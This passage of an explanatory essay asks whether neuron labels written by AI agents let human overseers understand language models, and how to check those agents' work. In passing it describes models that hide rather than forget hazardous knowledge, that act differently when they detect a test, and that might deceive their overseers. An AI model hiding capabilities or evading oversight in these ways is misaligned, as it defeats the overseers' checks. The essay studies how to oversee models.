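| Corner of a pool table | Inactive | Active |
| Cat curled up asleep, with no V in sight | Active | Inactive |
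| Snail's shell | Inactive | Inactive |

The pool table picture supports the label "V shapes". The sleeping cat picture matters too, because Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature. If the neuron responds to the sleeping cat, an overseer who knows only the new label will get that picture wrong.

Cammarata explains most other apparent mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but he finds 99 to 100% of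 those in the new version's last layer easy to interpret. This is good evidence that a network's design affects how readable it is, so an overseer can't assume her own model is as readable as the improved one.

### What the percentages count

For language models, Cammarata counts poles, where a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. The sign matters because the neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the information passing through the model, so a negative activation adds the opposite of what a positive one does.

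In many recent models, the activation is the product of two numbers,

activation = SiLU(*g*) × *u*, where SiLU(*g*) = *g* / (1 + e^(−*g*)).

The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into small negative ones. With *g* = 3 and *u* = 2 the activation is about 5.7, and with *g* = 3 and *u* = −2 it is about −5.7. But *g* = −3 and *u* = −2 also give a positive activation, of about 0.3. The four combinations of signs therefore produce only two poles. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a tool for viewing the four combinations separately and found that they sometimes have quite different functions. One pole can therefore have two functions, although one of them may involve only weak activations.

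The three percentages in the debate have different meanings.

| Model and year | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons with an explanation that passed an automatic score | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles with one main job | about 90% |

The sample of 500 comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, and the other two figures come from the essay. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 7% more of the poles have two related jobs, and Cammarata's team does not yet understand 2 to 4%. Even if 90% of poles have one job, the share of neurons with one job at each pole may be lower. If a neuron's two poles were independent, that share would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and many of those neurons would have two jobs, one per pole.

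The rise from 1.7% to 90% in the table does not measure progress. The 2023 figure rests on the label scores that Bills and colleagues introduced in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. A neuron with one clear job failed if GPT-4, which wrote the labels, didn't spot it, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 explained neurons worse than people did. The result also depended on the pass mark. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8, while the 1.7% comes from the project's most generous measure. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, also warns that the two figures are not a like-for-like comparison, though he considers the essay a solid contribution.

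### How loosely "one job" is defined

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look to him like mixtures. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

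Other researchers' results show how much the definition matters. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents to separate out the individual conditions a neuron responds to, then groups similar ones. One version of the method found about five groups per neuron in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B. That model is different from Cammarata's, but someone who counts groups like these will seldom find a neuron with only one meaning.

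Cammarata agrees that the percentage depends on what one counts as a single thing, for instance whether the same idiom in two languages is one thing or two. It also depends on how weak an activation one considers. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. He included a number mainly because early reviewers wanted one, and he thinks little depends on it. He considers it more important to ask why things share a neuron.

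That is a reasonable answer for a scientist who wants to know whether networks mix concepts arbitrarily, but an overseer wants to know whether the label lets her predict what the neuron responds to. The links from "iy" to "diy" and from "diy" to "do it yourself" both make sense, but with enough such links an agent could connect almost anything. Nobody who had only the label "iy" would expect the neuron to respond to "do it yourself".

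The examiner can measure how lenient the agents are by giving them fake neurons. She combines the texts that most activate one neuron with those that most activate another, chosen at random, and asks the agents whether the result has one main job. Suppose they accept every neuron that really has one job, and a share *f* of the mixtures. If the true share of neurons with one job is *t*, they will report

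*t* + (1 − *t*)*f*.

A report of 90% then means that *t* is about 83% if *f* is 0.4, but only 50% if *f* is 0.8.

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence by testing what the labels can do. Agents described neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the researchers gave the descriptions to another model, the judge. The judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage when the alternative was random text. When the researchers switched a neuron off, substituting the strong activations that the judge predicted repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The judge also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

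The first test is fairly easy because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron. An accuracy of 95% is also less impressive than it seems when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose the neuron responds to 1 passage in 1,000, and the judge misses 5% of those passages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so only about 2% of its flags would be right. The judge was also a model, so the test shows that the descriptions contain usable information, but not whether people can use it.

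Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated meanings. They find that strong activations matter most to the model's predictions and are also the easiest to describe. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the model they studied raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

A label can also be accurate and still leave out what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that pushes the model towards writing "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. They also looked at what neurons add to the output, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases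 they sampled. This supports Cammarata, although it measures something different again, because a neuron can have two unrelated functions and never perform both at once.

Earlier labels also looked convincing at first. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a sparse-autoencoder feature that researchers took to mean "God". On closer inspection, such a feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to God.

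### What a random sample leaves out

Suppose the agents' judgements on the 500 neurons of GPT-2 XL were all correct. The usual margin of error for the 70% would be

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.04,

or about 4 percentage points either way. That is precise enough for a statement about the average neuron. But the other 30% of the model comes to about 92,000 neurons, and with the margin of error the number could be anywhere from 80,000 to 104,000. The sample doesn't show which ones they are.

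Even a perfect result could miss errors, as it could when an overseer predicts outputs. If 1% of all the labels were wrong, an examiner who checked 300 at random would still have about a 5% chance of finding no mistakes (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In GPT-2 XL, 1% of the labels would be about 3,000 neurons.

The part an overseer worries about may be much smaller than that. If ten neurons made the model behave dangerously in some rare situation, a random sample of 500 would have a 1.6% chance of including any of them. She would do better to look where the danger is likely to be, for example among neurons that are active when the model handles passwords, but then she has to guess correctly what the danger is.

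Someone with a correct label for every neuron still wouldn't know how the neurons work together. Hindustan Times reports a deliberately silly example from Nanda, in which a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Neither label would alarm anyone, and an agent can't test all of GPT-2 XL's roughly 47 billion pairs of neurons, let alone every group of three.

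The same happens on a small scale with the negation claim. Agents might correctly label one of the classifier's neurons "negators" and another "harsh criticism", and the summary might then describe the classifier as reversing criticism after a negator. The summary could still be wrong, because neither label covers what happens when both neurons are active. The overseer should ask for an experiment on the two together before she believes the summary.

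Cammarata is more hopeful about this. He compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle, where each piece someone understands limits what the neighbouring pieces can be. He suggests that mapping a whole network may even be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. If agents wrongly label a neuron, its connections to well-understood neurons may expose the mistake. He also hopes that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but he calls that idea highly speculative.

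The number of pieces keeps growing as models get larger, though. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their prediction error is allowed to rise by 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's companion paper. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one label per second, a person would need about 79 hours to read the labels of the neurons behind one token of the largest model's output.

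The overseer would have to rely on a summary of a few important neurons. If the summary covers 20 neurons, and each label has a 90% chance of being right independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. One wrong label may not matter much, but she has no way to know which label is wrong.

Information may also be compressed as it passes between neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees with Cammarata about the neurons themselves but expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total that carries information between layers. If so, that information could be hard to read even if the neurons are easy to read.

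### Checking the agents' work

An examiner can check work delegated to AI agents without repeating all of it. She chooses what to check after the agents have finished, so that they can't take special care over those parts. She draws one random sample from all the labels and another from the labels the summary relies on, where a mistake does more damage.

*People label the sample blind.* They see the texts that activate a neuron and those that don't, but not the agents' label. If they saw it first, they would probably look for reasons to agree with it. Two people can describe the same neuron in different words, so the examiner should check whether the person's label and the agents' label predict the same activations on new texts, rather than compare their wording.

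*People write predictions before they see activations.* Cammarata describes a neuron for feeling vindicated when a cheap purchase turns out better than an expensive one. A reviewer given this label could predict the neuron's response to a story about a bargain kettle that outlasts a designer one. She should also get stories that nearly fit the label, because random text would make it look better than it is. For example, the bargain kettle could break, or someone could feel vindicated about a weather forecast.

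*Agents from a different model family repeat the work.* Their findings are partly independent of the first team's, but different model families are trained on much of the same text and may share habits. Both teams may also use the same faulty tool. In Cammarata's audit, some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations looked unrelated to ships, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text. A second team using the same tool would have missed it too, so the second team should use different software as well as a different model.

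*The examiner adds false labels.* Without them, she can't tell whether reviewers who approve everything are looking at good labels or aren't paying attention. Suppose she gives them 200 labels, of which she has made 20 false by exchanging labels between similar neurons. They catch 14 of the 20, and they also find 9 mistakes among the 180 labels that the agents wrote. If they notice real mistakes as often as planted ones, the number of real mistakes is about

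9 / (14/20) ≈ 13,

or 7% of the 180. If the planted mistakes were easier to notice, the true number is higher. The examiner should therefore copy the kinds of error that agents make, such as a label that is slightly too broad.

Checking labels won't reveal what the summary left out. To find omissions, the examiner can pick some of the model's behaviours at random and check whether a reader of the summary would have expected them.

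Most of this tests the agents, so the overseer still has to take her own closed-book test. The comparison group should read the neuron labels but not the summary's account of how the neurons work together. If she does no better than that group, she has learned the labels but not how the model works. Someone should also ask her which labels in the summary the reviewers checked and what they found. If she can't answer, she is trusting the agents without knowing how reliable they are.

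### Whether people need to understand at all

All this checking takes a lot of work, so it needs a clear purpose. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that people should learn how AI models work before the models become much more powerful. Goodfire's *intentional design* recounts his comparison of AI to a bus that its passengers can't slow down but can try to steer. Horvitz and West (2026) also argue for pursuing human understanding.

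*The Beauty of Something Grown* says that success might let engineers turn down the parts of a model that make it cheat or deceive, find out exactly why it did something strange, and watch its internals for deception while people use it. The essay welcomes Cammarata's work but says that he may be wrong, or right about neurons and wrong about what follows. It also quotes Chris Olah's remark that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

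Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability would not reliably show whether an AI is deceptive, since a search that finds no deception may have missed it. He didn't expect other methods to be highly reliable either, and wanted interpretability as one defence among several. Yoshua Bengio went further in a 2024 talk quoted in Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad*. He doesn't think people will ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons, although they may get some interesting clues. He would rather have AI systems reach their answers in steps that people can interpret.

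Some people would give up the goal of understanding the model and ask for tested guarantees of behaviour instead. To decide whether to release a model, an overseer needs to know how often it does harm. Tests can measure this directly, whereas inferring it from an account of neurons takes many steps. People also ran steam engines long before they had thermodynamics. If the overseer of the sentiment classifier only needs an error rate below 1% on ordinary reviews, she can test it on a few hundred random ones without studying its neurons.

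Shone and Dunlap's second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, gives this argument some support. They used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Someone who already knows what harm to look for, and has examples of it, may get little from understanding the neurons.

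The same study also shows that behavioural tests can miss knowledge a model still has. Developers sometimes train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, then ask it questions and count the wrong answers. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tried appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and they used neurons to help show how. Such a model could pass the test but still give a dangerous answer if someone found the right prompt or trained it a little more. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models when nobody had the labelled examples needed to train a classifier.

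A test result is also weaker than the word "guarantee" suggests. It holds only for inputs like the ones tested, and only if the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test. That seems acceptable for a film-review classifier, whose mistakes do little harm. For a model that might do something catastrophic once in a million uses, no practical number of ordinary tests would be enough, and even an incomplete explanation of what could trigger the behaviour would be very useful.

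None of this requires a person to understand the model. Agents could find the hidden knowledge, confirm it by experiment, retrain the model and tell the overseer that the problem is solved. But then she has to decide whether to believe them. She can do that without knowing what every neuron does, if she understands the experiment well enough to say which result would have shown that the agents were wrong.
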